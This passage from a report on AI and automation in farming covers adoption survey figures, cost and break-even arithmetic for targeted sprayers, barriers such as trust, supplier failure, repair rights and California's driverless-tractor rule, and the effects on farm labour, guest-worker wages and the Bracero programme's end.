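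Even so, the 48 per cent figure covers 166 people and is more than three times Bushel's figure for current use. It is better evidence of how often users return to AI than of how many American farmers use it.

### Official figures by farm size

The estimated share of US farms using any kind of precision agriculture fell from 27 per cent in 2023 to 22 per cent in 2025, according to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025). The fall may not be real, because the service moved the question to a different survey in 2025 and the response rate dropped from 54.0 to 35.8 per cent, according to its *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership) Methodology and Quality Measures* (2025). In Tennessee, the estimated share fell from 31 to 12 per cent over the same two years. Farmers rarely remove guidance systems from tractors,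 so the change of survey and small state samples are more likely explanations than farmers giving up the technology.

The share varied widely between states in both years. In 2025 it was 42 per cent in Illinois and 41 per cent in Nebraska, where row crops dominate, but 14 per cent in Texas and 4 per cent in West Virginia.

Farm size matters even more. *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (USDA Economic Research Service, 2024) compares small family farms, which take in less than $350,000 a year, with large-scale ones, which take in at least $1 million.

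| Technology, 2023 | Small family farms | Large-scale family farms |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic steering | 9% | 70% |
| Yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps | 13% | 68% |
| Variable-rate spreading, spraying or sowing | 5% | 45% |
| Wearable sensors for livestock | 1% | 12% |

*The first three rows cover farms that harvested crops, and the last covers farms that sold livestock or livestock products.*

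Midsize farms fall in between, with 52 per cent using automatic steering and 32 per cent using variable-rate equipment. None of the tools in the table needs deep learning.

In 2023, 19 per cent of large-scale dairy farms used robotic milking, compared with 3 per cent of herds of 500 or more cows in earlier surveys. The large-scale category includes many of the mid-sized herds that favour robots, because a dairy reaches the $1 million sales threshold with roughly 190 cows.

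AGDAILY reports that in McKinsey's previous survey, in 2024, farms of more than 2,500 acres (1,000 hectares) were 45 per cent more likely to use farm technology than those under 100 acres. This is most likely because large farms can spread the cost over more land.

### Counting farms and counting land

Because large farms adopt first, a tool can cover half the land while most farms do without it. Small family farms make up 86 per cent of American farms but have only 23 per cent of the harvested cropland. Midsize and large-scale family farms are 10 per cent of farms and have 67 per cent of it. Suppose that 9 per cent of small farms and 60 per cent of the bigger ones have automatic steering, and leave out the few farms that families do not own:

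*share of farms = (0.86 × 9 + 0.10 × 60) ÷ 0.96 ≈ 14%*

*share of cropland = (0.23 × 9 + 0.67 × 60) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 47%*

The calculation is rough because many small farms grow no crops, but it shows why adoption figures based on acres and those based on farms can differ more than threefold. Deere reports See & Spray use in acres, while surveys of AI use count farmers, so the two are not comparable.

### The S-shaped curve

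Automatic steering is the best-documented case of a digital tool spreading across American farmland. *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era* (McFadden, Njuki and Griffin, 2023) uses government surveys in which interviewers visit farms and ask about one randomly chosen field. Farmers used automatic steering on 5.3 per cent of maize land in 2001 and 58 per cent in 2016. Precision Farming Dealer's *Precision Ag Slowly Gains Acceptance* reports 45 per cent for 2010.

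Plotted against time, such figures often form an S. Few farmers buy at first, because the tool is expensive and hardly anyone has seen it work. Adoption speeds up as prices fall and farmers watch their neighbours, then slows when those who remain have little to gain. A common formula for this is

*yearly rise = r × A × (1 − A/K)*

where *A* is the share that has adopted, *K* is the ceiling at which adoption stops, and *r* sets the speed. The three maize figures fit a ceiling of about 60 per cent and an *r* of about 0.38. On that curve, steering gains 1.7 percentage points a year when it covers 5 per cent of the land, 5.7 points at 30 per cent, and 1.7 points again at 55 per cent.

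The ceiling is hard to know in advance. A curve that rises towards 100 per cent can also pass through the figures for 2001 and 2016, but it gives 28 per cent for 2010, far below the true figure. Nobody could have told the two curves apart in 2001. Even the 60 per cent ceiling is fitted to only three points, and other crops have passed it. By 2019 farmers used automatic steering on 64.5 per cent of cotton land and 72.9 per cent of sorghum land.

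Use of some tools levels off much sooner. McFadden and colleagues found that GPS-based soil maps stopped spreading between 2009 and 2011 on several crops, while their use was still low. Griffin told K-State Research and Extension (2023) that farmers were using data tools such as yield and soil maps on less than a quarter of planted land.

### Will robots and chatbots follow the same curve?

The small share of farmers who use robots today is therefore weak evidence of whether their use will spread. Robot use may grow as automatic steering did after 2001, or it may soon stall as the use of soil maps did.

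The reasons farmers gave for buying older tools are a better guide to adoption. Among farms with automatic steering in 2023, 64 per cent cited reducing fatigue, 50 per cent cited saving labour, and 21 per cent said it came as standard on the machine. Automatic steering helps from the first day without extra work from the driver, whereas a soil map is useful only if the farmer works out what to do differently because of it.

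Like automatic steering, Deere's driverless tillage and See & Spray save the farmer something at once and can come with the next tractor or sprayer. But farmers replace large machines slowly, and steering took 15 years to spread from 5 to 58 per cent of maize land. Laser weeders and fruit pickers are separate purchases for particular crops, so they could become standard in organic baby leaves or greenhouse tomatoes and still barely show up in a survey of all farms.

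Farmers don't have to wait for a new machine to use a chatbot, and 82 per cent of American farms had a smartphone in 2025, so use can grow much faster than it did for automated steering. It can also fall faster, because a farmer who loses interest hasn't spent $25,000 on a kit. Weekly use would therefore be a much better measure of lasting adoption than the share of farmers who have ever tried a chatbot.

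There is no adoption curve for AI on farms yet, because Bushel and Purdue both asked about AI for the first time in 2026. Bushel surveys farmers every year, so its next report could add a second data point if it asks the same question of a similar group. The group may not be similar, because the share of Bushel's respondents under 50 rose from 28.8 to 38.4 per cent in a single year, and younger farmers use AI more.

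## What keeps farmers from adopting them?

Cost is the best-documented barrier. It affects small farms most, because a machine's yearly cost is nearly the same whether it covers 200 acres or 2,000. Low crop prices, doubts about AI advice and the risk that a supplier will close also discourage buyers. Less evidence shows that disputes over data and repairs slow adoption. Safety rules matter mainly in California, which bars most driverless machines from fields where people are working. Smallholders face different obstacles, because most of the tools available to them are delivered by phone.

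### Cost and farm size

Suppose a farmer adds a $50,000 camera kit to a sprayer, a price within Deere's range for upgrades. By Penn State Extension's method, a machine at that price costs $7,800 a year over ten years. On an average soybean field with $20 an acre of herbicide, the kit saves $16.17 an acre over a season with two sprayings, after Deere's fee. The gain per acre is then

*gain = 16.17 − 7,800 ÷ A*

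where *A* is the number of acres the farm sprays.

| Acres | Yearly cost of the kit per acre | Gain per acre if the farmer owns the kit | Gain per acre if a contractor owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $39.00 | −$22.83 | $10.17 |
| 500 | $15.60 | $0.57 | $10.17 |
| 1,000 | $7.80 | $8.37 | $10.17 |
| 2,000 | $3.90 | $12.27 | $10.17 |

*Leaves out slower driving and any change in yield. The last column is for farms that already hire a contractor to spray, and assumes that targeted spraying costs $3 an acre more each time.*

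Owning the kit breaks even at about 480 acres and is more profitable than hiring a contractor above 1,300 acres. A contractor who sprays 10,000 acres a year with the same kit pays 78 cents an acre for it, so a $3 surcharge leaves room for travel, wear and profit. Five neighbours with 200 acres each could share a sprayer, which would bring the kit's cost to $7.80 an acre. Each would gain $8.37 an acre, instead of losing $22.83 by buying a kit alone.

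Sharing works only if the machine can reach every farm in time. A wide sprayer can cover those 1,000 acres in about a working day, even if turning and refilling take up half the time. Braga Fresh's laser weeder covers 14 acres a day, so it can treat only about 56 acres in the roughly four days when the weeds are the right size. Braga staggers its sowing to get round this, but neighbours who all sow in the same week could not share one.

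Farmers with small fields pay more per acre for targeted sprayers and also save less herbicide with them. In Temple's *Targeted-Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns*, the weed scientist John Wallace of Penn State University describes spraying records from about 75 Pennsylvania fields. The machine sprayed a larger share of the smaller fields because weeds are thickest along the edges. If the weedy strip is 10 metres wide, it takes up about 16 per cent of a square 15-acre field but only 5 per cent of a 160-acre one.

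When farmers hire a machine instead of buying it, the contractor or manufacturer bears its cost and needs enough customers to cover it. Too few customers may be why the weeding company FarmWise, which offered its robots as a service, failed. Ambrook's *Not Every Shiny Robot Is a Solution* (2026) attributes the failure to the price of the machine, which was too high for most farmers. A company that rents out expensive robots to too few growers, like a farmer with too few acres, cannot recover their cost.

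### Thin margins

In McKinsey's surveys, the share of farmers who plan to spend more, minus the share who plan to spend less, fell by 24 points between 2024 and 2026. If the price of soybeans falls by $1 a bushel, a farm that harvests 50 bushels an acre loses $50 an acre, about three times what the camera kit saves. On 1,000 acres, the loss is $50,000, the price of the kit.

Low crop prices can therefore stop a purchase that would pay for itself. *Why agtech startups fail and what we can learn* (Chandra and Lal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 irrigation upgrade in Nebraska that stalls when crop prices dip. *Farmers are buying precision tech but cost still stalls deals* (Kervin, 2026) reports a similar problem in a survey of 217 American and Canadian farmers by the machinery maker CNH, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

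One remedy is to tie payment to results, as Deere's fee on unsprayed acres partly does. Chandra and Lal also suggest combining new tools with loans, insurance incentives or guaranteed contracts to buy the crop. The camera system's rising share of Deere's sprayer orders suggests that farmers with money to spend still favour a tool that cuts this season's bills, but that share excludes farmers who put off buying a sprayer.

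### Trust

In MorganMyers's survey of 166 American producers, 24 per cent said they fully or somewhat trusted AI recommendations for their farms, Kiowa County Press reports. Allowing for random error alone, the true share could be between about 17 and 31 per cent. Another 45 per cent of those surveyed said they would be uncomfortable letting AI influence real decisions. The producers' main concern was accuracy.

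Low trust does not stop farmers from using chatbots. If 48 per cent use AI tools every week and 24 per cent trust the recommendations, at least half of the weekly users do not trust them. That is sensible if they mostly use AI for research and drafting, where they can check the result. Low trust matters more for decisions such as when to spray or how much fertiliser to buy.

When MorganMyers asked producers what would raise their trust in AI, 62 per cent chose real-world farm results, 30 per cent the ability to override the AI and 27 per cent transparent data sources. Suppliers can add an override quickly, but farm results take years to collect because most crops are harvested once a year and the weather is different each time.

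Suppose a targeted sprayer adds 2 bushels an acre to soybean yields, the average in Deere's trials. To check, a farmer could spray pairs of neighbouring strips, one targeted and one broadcast, and compare the harvests. Soil and drainage also differ between strips, so the gap within a pair might vary with a standard deviation of 5 bushels. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual level of statistical significance, the farmer needs

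*n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)² = (2.8 × 5 ÷ 2)² = 49 pairs*

where *s* is the standard deviation and *d* is the gain. At four pairs a year, that takes 12 years, and the sprayer's software will have changed many times by then. A saving on herbicide, by contrast, appears on the screen the same day. This may be one reason why targeted spraying has spread faster than software that advises farmers what to grow.

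Farmers can shorten the wait by pooling their tests. Twelve farms with four pairs each could finish in one season, although they might all have the same weather. Wallace has begun such trials in commercial fields, with money from Pennsylvania's soybean board. In the 2025 trial strips, targeted spraying covered only about 10 per cent of the ground, but it reached 83 per cent of the weeds, compared with 97 per cent for broadcast spraying. Early users elsewhere in the state said the weather made it hard to spray on time that year. Wallace planned to repeat the trials in 2026 with more farms.

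### When the supplier closes

A buyer also has to trust the supplier to stay in business. In the University of Nebraska white paper *Why AgTech Startups Fail?*, Chandra and Lal (2026) studied 18 farm-technology companies publicly known to have closed in 2025. They attribute nearly half of the closures to high costs and slow adoption, and 30 per cent to a failure to raise more money. They call the main pattern the "Cost-Adoption Mismatch Effect", in which a product works but costs more to buy and run than farmers can afford.

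This explanation fits robots and sensors better than the rest of the list. AgTechNavigator's *Why agtech start-ups failed last year* (2026) lists only two robotics companies and three sensor makers among the 18. The largest group was vertical farms, which grow salad and other crops indoors. The article counts six, and Chandra and Lal count seven. Vertical farms sell food, so farmers' reluctance to buy equipment cannot explain their closures. High energy bills are a better explanation.

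The white paper also covers only companies that failed, so it cannot show that makers of expensive products are more likely to close. The two main causes of failure overlap as well, since a company with few customers will struggle to attract investors. How long the companies lasted is more useful to a buyer, because a machine with a ten-year life can easily outlast its maker. Digital and sensor firms that needed little capital closed after two to six years, while vertical farms and insect-protein companies that raised large sums lasted 5 to 15 years.

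New suppliers are also finding it harder to raise money. Vizda Industrial's *AgTech Funding Slowdown Deepens As Investors Favor Fewer, Larger Bets* (2026) cites data from Crunchbase showing that farm start-ups raised $4.4 billion in 784 deals in 2025, down from a record $10.5 billion in 1,419 deals in 2021. By 7 May 2026, they had raised about $1.4 billion in 187 deals. At that pace, they would raise about $4 billion in 540 deals over the year, a fall from 2025 of less than a tenth in money and almost a third in deals. Investors often report deals late, which exaggerates the fall, but small start-ups seem to be the worst affected.

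When a manufacturer closes, the harm to the owner depends on how much the machine relies on the company. A weeding robot needs spare parts, and its neural network needs new training pictures when the farm grows a variety it does not recognise, as happened with Braga's arugula. If the software also has to connect to the company's servers, the machine may stop working when the company closes.

Farmers could lose a lot of money if a machine's maker closed. Braga spreads the price of a $1.2 million laser weeder over five years, at $102 an acre. If the maker closed after two years and the machine became worthless, that cost would rise to $255 an acre. Braga's total weeding bill would then be about $703 an acre, still below the $900 it used to pay for hand weeding. Triangle Farms, which weeds fewer acres with its machine, would pay an extra $360,000 a year, wiping out most of its $430,000 saving.

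Sometimes another company buys what is left of a supplier. The produce company Taylor Farms bought FarmWise's assets, and Caterpillar bought Monarch's technology, but a buyer doesn't necessarily take on repairs for the old customers. An add-on kit is a safer purchase than a whole machine. A farmer can also ask for a contract that releases the software and repair manuals if the supplier closes, although a small farm has little power to insist on one.

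### Who controls the data

Data ownership and privacy were also among the main concerns in MorganMyers's survey. In most countries nobody owns a yield map the way a farmer owns a tractor, because property law rarely covers facts. The contract mostly determines what the farmer and the software company can each do with the map. A farmer may worry that a supplier will use the records to set prices, or that a landlord will use them to raise the rent. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given users of connected machines a right to the data those machines produce, including a right to pass it to another company.

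Farms that have the data may still struggle to use it if each system stores it differently. *The first job AI found on farm?* (Morrison, 2026) describes four large British farms, covering 7,500 hectares in total, that use AI mainly to extract records from separate systems and put them into a common form. AI is lowering this barrier, since work that once needed a programmer now needs someone who can check the result. Smaller farms would benefit too, but they have less data to combine and nobody whose job is to do it.

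### The right to repair

Modern farm machines often need the maker's software to diagnose a fault or accept a new electronic part. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Deere, alleging that it gave its full repair software only to its own dealers and that this led to delays and higher prices.

In July 2026, the FTC and five states announced a settlement that would require Deere, for ten years, to offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources it gives its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. These include tools to clear fault codes, pair new electronic parts with the machine and restart it after an emissions fault. Deere would have to offer future tools once more than half of its American dealers have them. Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026) also reports a ban on retaliation by dealers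 and a $1 million payment to the five states. The order takes effect only when a judge signs it, and the FTC's case page still listed the matter as pending in late July.

Farmers also sued Deere, which agreed in April to settle for $99 million with no finding of wrongdoing, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026). The settlement covers more than 200,000 people who bought repairs between January 2018 and May 2026, so the average payment would be less than $500 before lawyers' fees. A judge gave it preliminary approval in August, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Claims are due by 31 December, and the final hearing is on 19 January 2027. A Missouri farmer who was once a lead plaintiff has objected that the compensation is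 too small.

Cheaper repairs would make a camera sprayer or driverless tractor less risky to own. But Deere's machines sold widely before either settlement, so repair limits can't have stopped most buyers. Repair rights matter more on farms far from a dealer, and they help little with a start-up's robot if nobody else makes the parts.

### Rules for driverless machines

A 1977 California safety rule requires a driver at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving tractors. In 2022 the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, refused Monarch's request to drop the requirement. It later issued a memo allowing driverless machines only where no workers are in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields.

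Driverless sprayers could save a lot of labour. Hampton reports in *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors* that one person can monitor up to eight of them. They also keep people away from the chemicals. The memo allows driverless spraying in an empty orchard, but it is a bigger obstacle for fruit-picking robots, because people have to work nearby to pick the fruit the robots leave.

Unions and safety experts want better data before the state relaxes the rule. An advisory committee found almost no figures on injuries from driverless tractors, in California or abroad, because accident reports do not distinguish these tractors from ordinary ones. Without those figures, it is impossible to say whether driverless tractors make a field safer. Removing the driver prevents falls from the cab, but workers on foot depend on the network to recognise them.

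The agency's staff proposed four options, including leaving the rule alone, allowing only small, slow machines near workers, and approving each model before sale. Manufacturers objected that case-by-case approval would take too long. *California Advocacy* (2025), from their trade association, AEM, says that in November 2025 the Cal/OSHA standards board sent the committee back to find a faster solution. In August 2026 the legislature passed an employment bill without a compromise that would have allowed the machines statewide and required reports on injuries and lost jobs. In *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026), the California Farm Bureau says it believes union opposition ended the deal. The bureau, which opposes the ban, says no other state has one.

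The European Union regulates the machine's design instead of requiring a driver. Under its Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, a supervisor must be able to receive information from a driverless machine and stop it remotely. An outside body must assess safety parts whose behaviour changes through machine learning. Tractors come partly under a separate approval law, so a driverless tractor and a small weeding robot may go through different approval processes.

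California's rule is a serious barrier for growers of strawberries, lettuce and wine grapes, who have large labour bills. It has little effect on maize and soybean farmers elsewhere, and it allows laser weeders pulled by a tractor with a driver.

### What holds smallholders back

For a farmer with two hectares, the camera kit's yearly cost of $7,800 would come to $3,900 a hectare, far more than the $137 that farmers in the Odisha trial had been earning from rice. Contractors could spread the cost across a village, but they would have to move between hundreds of tiny plots, many of them too small for a wide boom to turn in. These obstacles make phones especially important to smallholders.

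A chatbot that answers questions about photos needs a smartphone, a signal and money for data, while a recorded message works on the simplest phone. The chatbot also may not work well in the farmer's language. The unusually well-educated users in the 60 Decibels survey probably face the fewest of these obstacles.

Women often face more of these barriers than men. In South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, they are less likely than men to use the internet on a phone. If the husband carries a household's only phone, a service that registers one number per household will reach him, even when his wife does the weeding. Registers drawn from land records can also miss women if the land is in a husband's or father's name. Local agents who read out the chatbot's answers, as in Malawi, can reach people without phones, but women benefit only if the agents visit them too.

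A farmer without credit may be unable to act on good advice, and one who borrows to follow it can lose more if the rains fail. Insurance would reduce that risk, but India's national crop insurance scheme still relies heavily on cutting and weighing crops from sample plots by hand. *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture* (Vedamurthy, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that claims are paid late when states, insurers and banks do not exchange data on time.

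India's soil-testing programme shows how poor data can undermine advice. In a national sample of 3,600 farmers, 82 per cent knew of the programme, but only 48 per cent said they followed its fertiliser recommendations. One soil sample covers several farms, so the result may not fit any of them well. The laboratories often deliver results too late for sowing, in documents that other software cannot easily read. More farmers follow the recommendations when an extension worker explains them.

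The government is trying to fix this by mapping plots and giving each farmer a digital identity. By 2024–25 it had mapped 253 million plots and issued 60 million identities. Vedamurthy and colleagues find that the rules on consent and access are still unclear and that no Indian farm dataset yet meets all five of their conditions for large-scale use by AI.

One review concludes that poor data, rather than weak algorithms, is the main obstacle to AI on Indian farms. That is convincing for advice about a single field, such as how much fertiliser to use, but not for every use of AI. The government sent AI monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers without knowing anything about their plots. The paper reviewed existing programmes and did not test whether farmers use more AI once their data improves.

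Mistakes also cost smallholders more. The World Bank's *No undo button* warns that one wrong pest diagnosis can cost a family a season's income, and argues that services need people to check the advice and adapt it to the farmer's means. Those people must be paid, and AgTechNavigator reports that several South Asian farm platforms, including BharatAgri and Jiva Ag, closed in 2025 because they spent heavily to attract customers who would pay little. Private firms are therefore unlikely to provide such checks for the poorest farmers without public money.

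### What a lower price would change

Halving the price of the camera kit would halve the break-even farm size, from about 480 acres to 240. Many midsize farms could then recover the cost, but smallholders still could not. Better and cheaper AI should improve speech recognition in local languages and make it easier to combine farm records. Cheaper smartphones would help households that have none, but when a household buys a second phone, it may not go to the woman who farms the land.

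Cheaper AI helps advice services much less, because most of their cost comes from signing up farmers and getting them to use the service. Lower prices could also make supplier failure more common, if a maker earns too little from each machine to keep mechanics on call.

Several barriers would remain even if the equipment were free. In California, an autonomous tractor would still need a driver when workers are in the field. Farmers would still have to wait until harvest to learn whether a tool had raised their yields, although cheaper equipment would let more of them run trials at the same time.

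## What happens to farm work and wages?

Robots reduce the hours of work that a crop needs. Whether anyone loses a job depends on whether the farm could have hired people to do that work. Many American growers say they cannot find enough workers, and their use of foreign guest workers has grown every year since 2012. But how many workers growers can find depends partly on the wage they offer. When the United States ended an earlier guest-worker programme in 1964, growers did not pay the remaining workers noticeably more. They bought machines where suitable ones existed and otherwise grew less. In low-income countries, where farming employs more than half of all workers, labour is usually too cheap for robots to replace.

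### How one machine changes total hours

A farm job is a collection of tasks, and a machine usually takes over part of one of them. The effect on a crop's total labour is

*hours after ÷ hours before = (1 − s × r) × (1 + g)*

where *s* is the task's share of all labour hours, *r* is the share of that task's hours the machine saves, and *g* is the growth in planted area.

Suppose weeding takes 20 per cent of a lettuce crop's labour hours and a robot cuts weeding hours by 60 per cent. Total hours per acre fall by only 12 per cent, because people still have to thin, irrigate and harvest the lettuce. Cheaper weeding also makes lettuce more profitable. If growers respond by planting 5 per cent more, total hours fall by about 8 per cent (0.88 × 1.05 = 0.924). They would have to plant nearly 14 per cent more to keep total hours unchanged, and the larger crop would probably push down the price.

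When a machine takes over a bigger task, the planted area has to grow even more to make up for the lost hours. If picking takes half of a fruit crop's hours and a robot does 60 per cent of it, the area would have to grow by 43 per cent. But somebody has to drive and repair the robot. If the lettuce robot saves 12 hours in every 100 but needs 2 hours of attention, total hours fall by about 5.5 per cent instead of 8. Those 2 hours may go to a mechanic rather than to anyone who used to weed.

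Suppose lettuce needs 100 hours of work an acre, a robot saves 12 of those hours, and a farm wants to plant 100 acres. If the farm can hire people for all 10,000 hours, the robot removes 1,200 hours of paid work. If it can hire people for only 8,800 hours, it can plant 88 acres without the robot or 100 acres with it. People work 8,800 hours either way, so nobody loses work and the farm grows 12 more acres of lettuce. Those who see farm robots as a threat to workers have the first case in mind, and those who say robots do jobs nobody wants have the second.

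### Do growers really lack workers?

American farms can hire foreigners for seasonal jobs on H-2A visas if the U.S. Department of Labor certifies that too few local workers are available. The department certified 349,867 positions between October 2025 and June 2026 (*H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program*, 2026), 10 per cent more than the 317,408 it certified in the same months a year earlier (*H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program*, 2025). About 81 per cent of the 2026 positions were for crop, nursery and greenhouse labourers, whose tasks include the weeding and picking that robots are meant to take over. Another 10 per cent were for equipment operators, whom driverless tractors could replace.

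The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest American farm lobby, says H-2A certifications have risen every fiscal year since 2012. They rose from 317,619 in 2021 to 398,258 in 2025, according to Castillo. Western Ag Network's *New AFBF Market Intel Report Reveals H-2A Program Use Continues to Soar* reports the federation's calculation that only 182 of more than 415,000 positions advertised in 2025 drew a domestic applicant.

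That figure shows that Americans rarely apply for these jobs as growers offer them, but not how many would apply if the pay were better or the contracts longer. Growers must advertise the jobs in the US before hiring abroad, and a grower who already has a foreign crew in mind has little reason to make the advertisement attractive.

The number of certifications also depends on how easy and cheap the programme is to use. Farm Policy News' *H-2A Guest Farmworker Certifications up 17% So Far in 2026* (2026) reports a surge in the first half of the fiscal year. The federation attributes the faster growth partly to an August 2025 court ruling that struck down a rule requiring growers to file separate applications for different duties. From April to June 2026, certifications were about 4 per cent lower than a year before, judging by the federation's and the department's figures. Some growers may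 have applied earlier.

If robots cut labour by 8 per cent, as in the lettuce example, across all 284,769 crop-labourer positions, growers would need about 22,000 fewer guest workers. The programme grew by more than that in nine months, so these jobs could be lost without the total falling. Most of the people who missed out would be in Mexico and other countries, and would not appear in American unemployment figures. Lydia DePillis of the New York Times, quoted in Farm Policy News, notes that guest workers earn far more than they would at home, though the programme has a history of fraud, trafficking and abuse.

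### The fight over guest workers' wages

The US Department of Labor sets a minimum wage for guest farm workers in each state or region to protect local workers' pay. In 2025 it ranged from about $15 an hour in the southeast to $20 in California, according to *DOL Reduces Wages for H-2A Workers* by the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours less immigration. For decades the department generally set the minimum at the average farm wage.

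In October 2025 the department changed how it sets the wage floor. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order on Parties’ Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department lowered the floor for entry-level jobs, which it expected to be 92 per cent of the total, to roughly the 17th percentile of wages. It also subtracted an amount for the free housing that growers must provide. Cooper (2026), in *Court Rules H-2A Wage Cut Violated Federal Law*, reports the United Farm Workers union's claim that pay fell by up to $7 an hour in some states. The union also says the department expected the change to transfer $2.46 billion a year from workers to employers. That is roughly $6,200 for each position certified in fiscal 2025.

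The U.S. Department of Labor justified the cut partly by saying that immigration enforcement had caused "acute labor shortages and instability". A shortage of workers ordinarily raises pay, but the department argued that growers needed cheaper guest workers to replace the roughly 42 per cent of farm workers who have no legal status. On 26 August 2026 the court found the new method unlawful, but it left the lower wage floors in place until the department produces another method. In *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026), the department warned growers that they might later owe back pay for work done since 2 September, though it disputes that a court can require this.

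Wage changes matter to robot makers as well as workers. In the budget that Charlton and colleagues built for apple growers in Washington, higher wages made a picking robot worth much more. Applying the same calculation to a fall in wages implies that a drop of about 20 per cent would cut the highest price worth paying for the robot from $79,000 to zero.

### Immigration raids and unpicked fruit

Some growers cut production when they suddenly lost workers during the enforcement campaign of 2025 and 2026. *Survey finds raids impacted California farm production* (Hampton, 2026) describes a survey of more than 500 Californian farmers by Michigan State University and the California Farm Bureau. Fewer than 1 per cent had lost workers directly to enforcement, but around 15 per cent had lost workers who were afraid of it, and about 14 per cent had cut production. Mark Lopez, a strawberry grower in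 Orange County, said that about 60 per cent of his 160 workers stayed away for two to three months, although no agents came to his farm. He then had to pay people to remove the rotten fruit.

*Quantifying the Economic Impact of 2025 ICE Raids on California's Agricultural Industry* (Li, 2025), which concentrates on the coastal city of Oxnard, uses an economic model to estimate much higher losses, of 20 to 40 per cent of farm workers and $3 billion to $7 billion in crops. Losses that large may have happened on particular farms, such as Lopez's, but they are hard to reconcile with a statewide survey in which most farmers reported no lost workers, although the survey did not measure the value of lost crops.

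The farmers who lost workers responded by growing less, using labour contractors and hiring guest workers. Hampton does not list robots among the responses, which makes sense because growers cannot choose a weeding or picking machine, adapt their fields and train a crew before the fruit spoils. Growers with several years to adjust make more changes. An earlier survey of more than 1,000 Californian farmers, conducted with UC Davis, found that they had raised wages and benefits but were still short of workers, and that many had switched to crops that need less labour or added automation.

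### Germany, Italy and Japan

When Germany barred foreign seasonal workers at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, it unintentionally tested whether local people would take farm jobs. *Seasonal workers wanted! Germany's seasonal labour migration regime and the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that few did, even though websites matched them with farms and financial incentives encouraged them to take the work. The ban was short, and in a pandemic people had other reasons to stay at home, so this is only moderate evidence that locals would refuse the work at any realistic wage.

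Poor working conditions may be part of the reason. *A theoretical interpretation of the interaction between formal and illegal institutions* reviews research on migrants in Italian farming, where severe exploitation often goes with informal hiring and *caporalato*, the illegal supply of workers by gangmasters. If growers can replace a badly paid job with a robot, they have less reason to improve it.

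Japan's problem is different because most of its farmers are over 65 and family members do much of the work. Tanaka and Sato (2026), in *Conceptual Design of an Ecosystem for Real Farm Data Collection*, estimate that robots could replace farm labour worth at most 2.2 trillion yen a year. They multiply 867,045 farm operations by about 2.5 million yen each, which covers the farmer's own income, hired labour and work clothing. The total is not a saving in wages, because a robot that helps a 75-year-old keep farming would leave much of that income with the farmer. The estimate also does not measure a labour shortage or hours saved.

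### The end of the Bracero programme

The best historical test of what happens when farm workers leave comes from the United States. From 1942 the Bracero programme, a set of agreements with Mexico, brought in workers on short contracts. At its height almost half a million came each year, mostly to farms. President Kennedy argued that these workers held down American farm workers' pay, and the government ended the programme on 31 December 1964.

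Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, examined whether pay then rose. They searched government archives for the number of braceros in each state and compared states that had relied on them to different degrees. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than 20 per cent of hired seasonal workers in 1955. Other states had a smaller share or none. The comparison takes the form

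*wage = the state's usual level + the national trend + γ × (the state's 1955 bracero share, counted only after the programme ended)*

The national trend removes the effect of anything that raised wages everywhere. If losing braceros raised pay, wages should have risen faster in the states that lost the most workers, and *γ* should be clearly positive.

Clemens and colleagues used a standard economic model to predict wages in a state where braceros had been 30 per cent of the workforce. Wages should have risen by about 12 per cent if growers had kept the same equipment, methods and crops, and by about 3 per cent if they had bought more equipment of the kind they already used. The data rule out both predictions. Wages rose no faster in the states that had relied most on braceros than in those that had used only a few, and the estimated effect on wages was slightly negative but statistically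 indistinguishable from zero. The number of American seasonal farm workers did not rise in the most reliant states either.

Growers' responses depended on the crop. Tomato harvesters that roughly doubled a worker's output had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought them. After the programme ended, Californian growers adopted them rapidly. Ohio's tomato growers, who had not depended on braceros, did not make this switch. Cotton and sugar beet growers appear to have mechanised in a similar way. Machines did not exist for most other crops that braceros had picked, such as strawberries, lettuce and asparagus. Of six such crops that the team examined, five had large and lasting falls in production in the affected states compared with other states.

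When some growers harvest by hand and others by machine, a grower who faces higher wages can switch, which explains why the remaining workers got no rise. As workers leave, machines take over more land, and the people still picking by hand earn about what they did before. A machine that is ready to use therefore limits wages. For the organic baby leaves at Braga Fresh, a laser weeder costs about $10 for each hour of hand weeding it replaces, compared with about $24 for an hour of hand weeding, so a large grower of baby leaves has little reason to raise a weeding crew's pay.

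Clemens and colleagues found little sign that unauthorised Mexican workers replaced the braceros and kept wages down without appearing in the figures. Official records show that more than 99.5 per cent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 went home, and border arrests did not rise much in the following years. A broader count of hired workers, which includes unauthorised ones, also suggests that few people replaced the braceros, although it is missing for 11 of 46 states. Support for the programme in Congress fell only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros, which makes it less likely that growers stopped defending it because they already had machines.

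The study tests how growers respond when workers leave, not what happens to workers when a cheap machine arrives. Americans did not replace the braceros, which supports the claim that farm jobs can go unfilled, but growers barely raised the pay that might have attracted Americans. The study also gives a reason to doubt that restricting immigration will raise farm wages today. Growers can instead buy robots that do the work or, where none can, grow less, as some Californian farmers did in 2025.

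### Hours, skill, pay and safety on farms with robots

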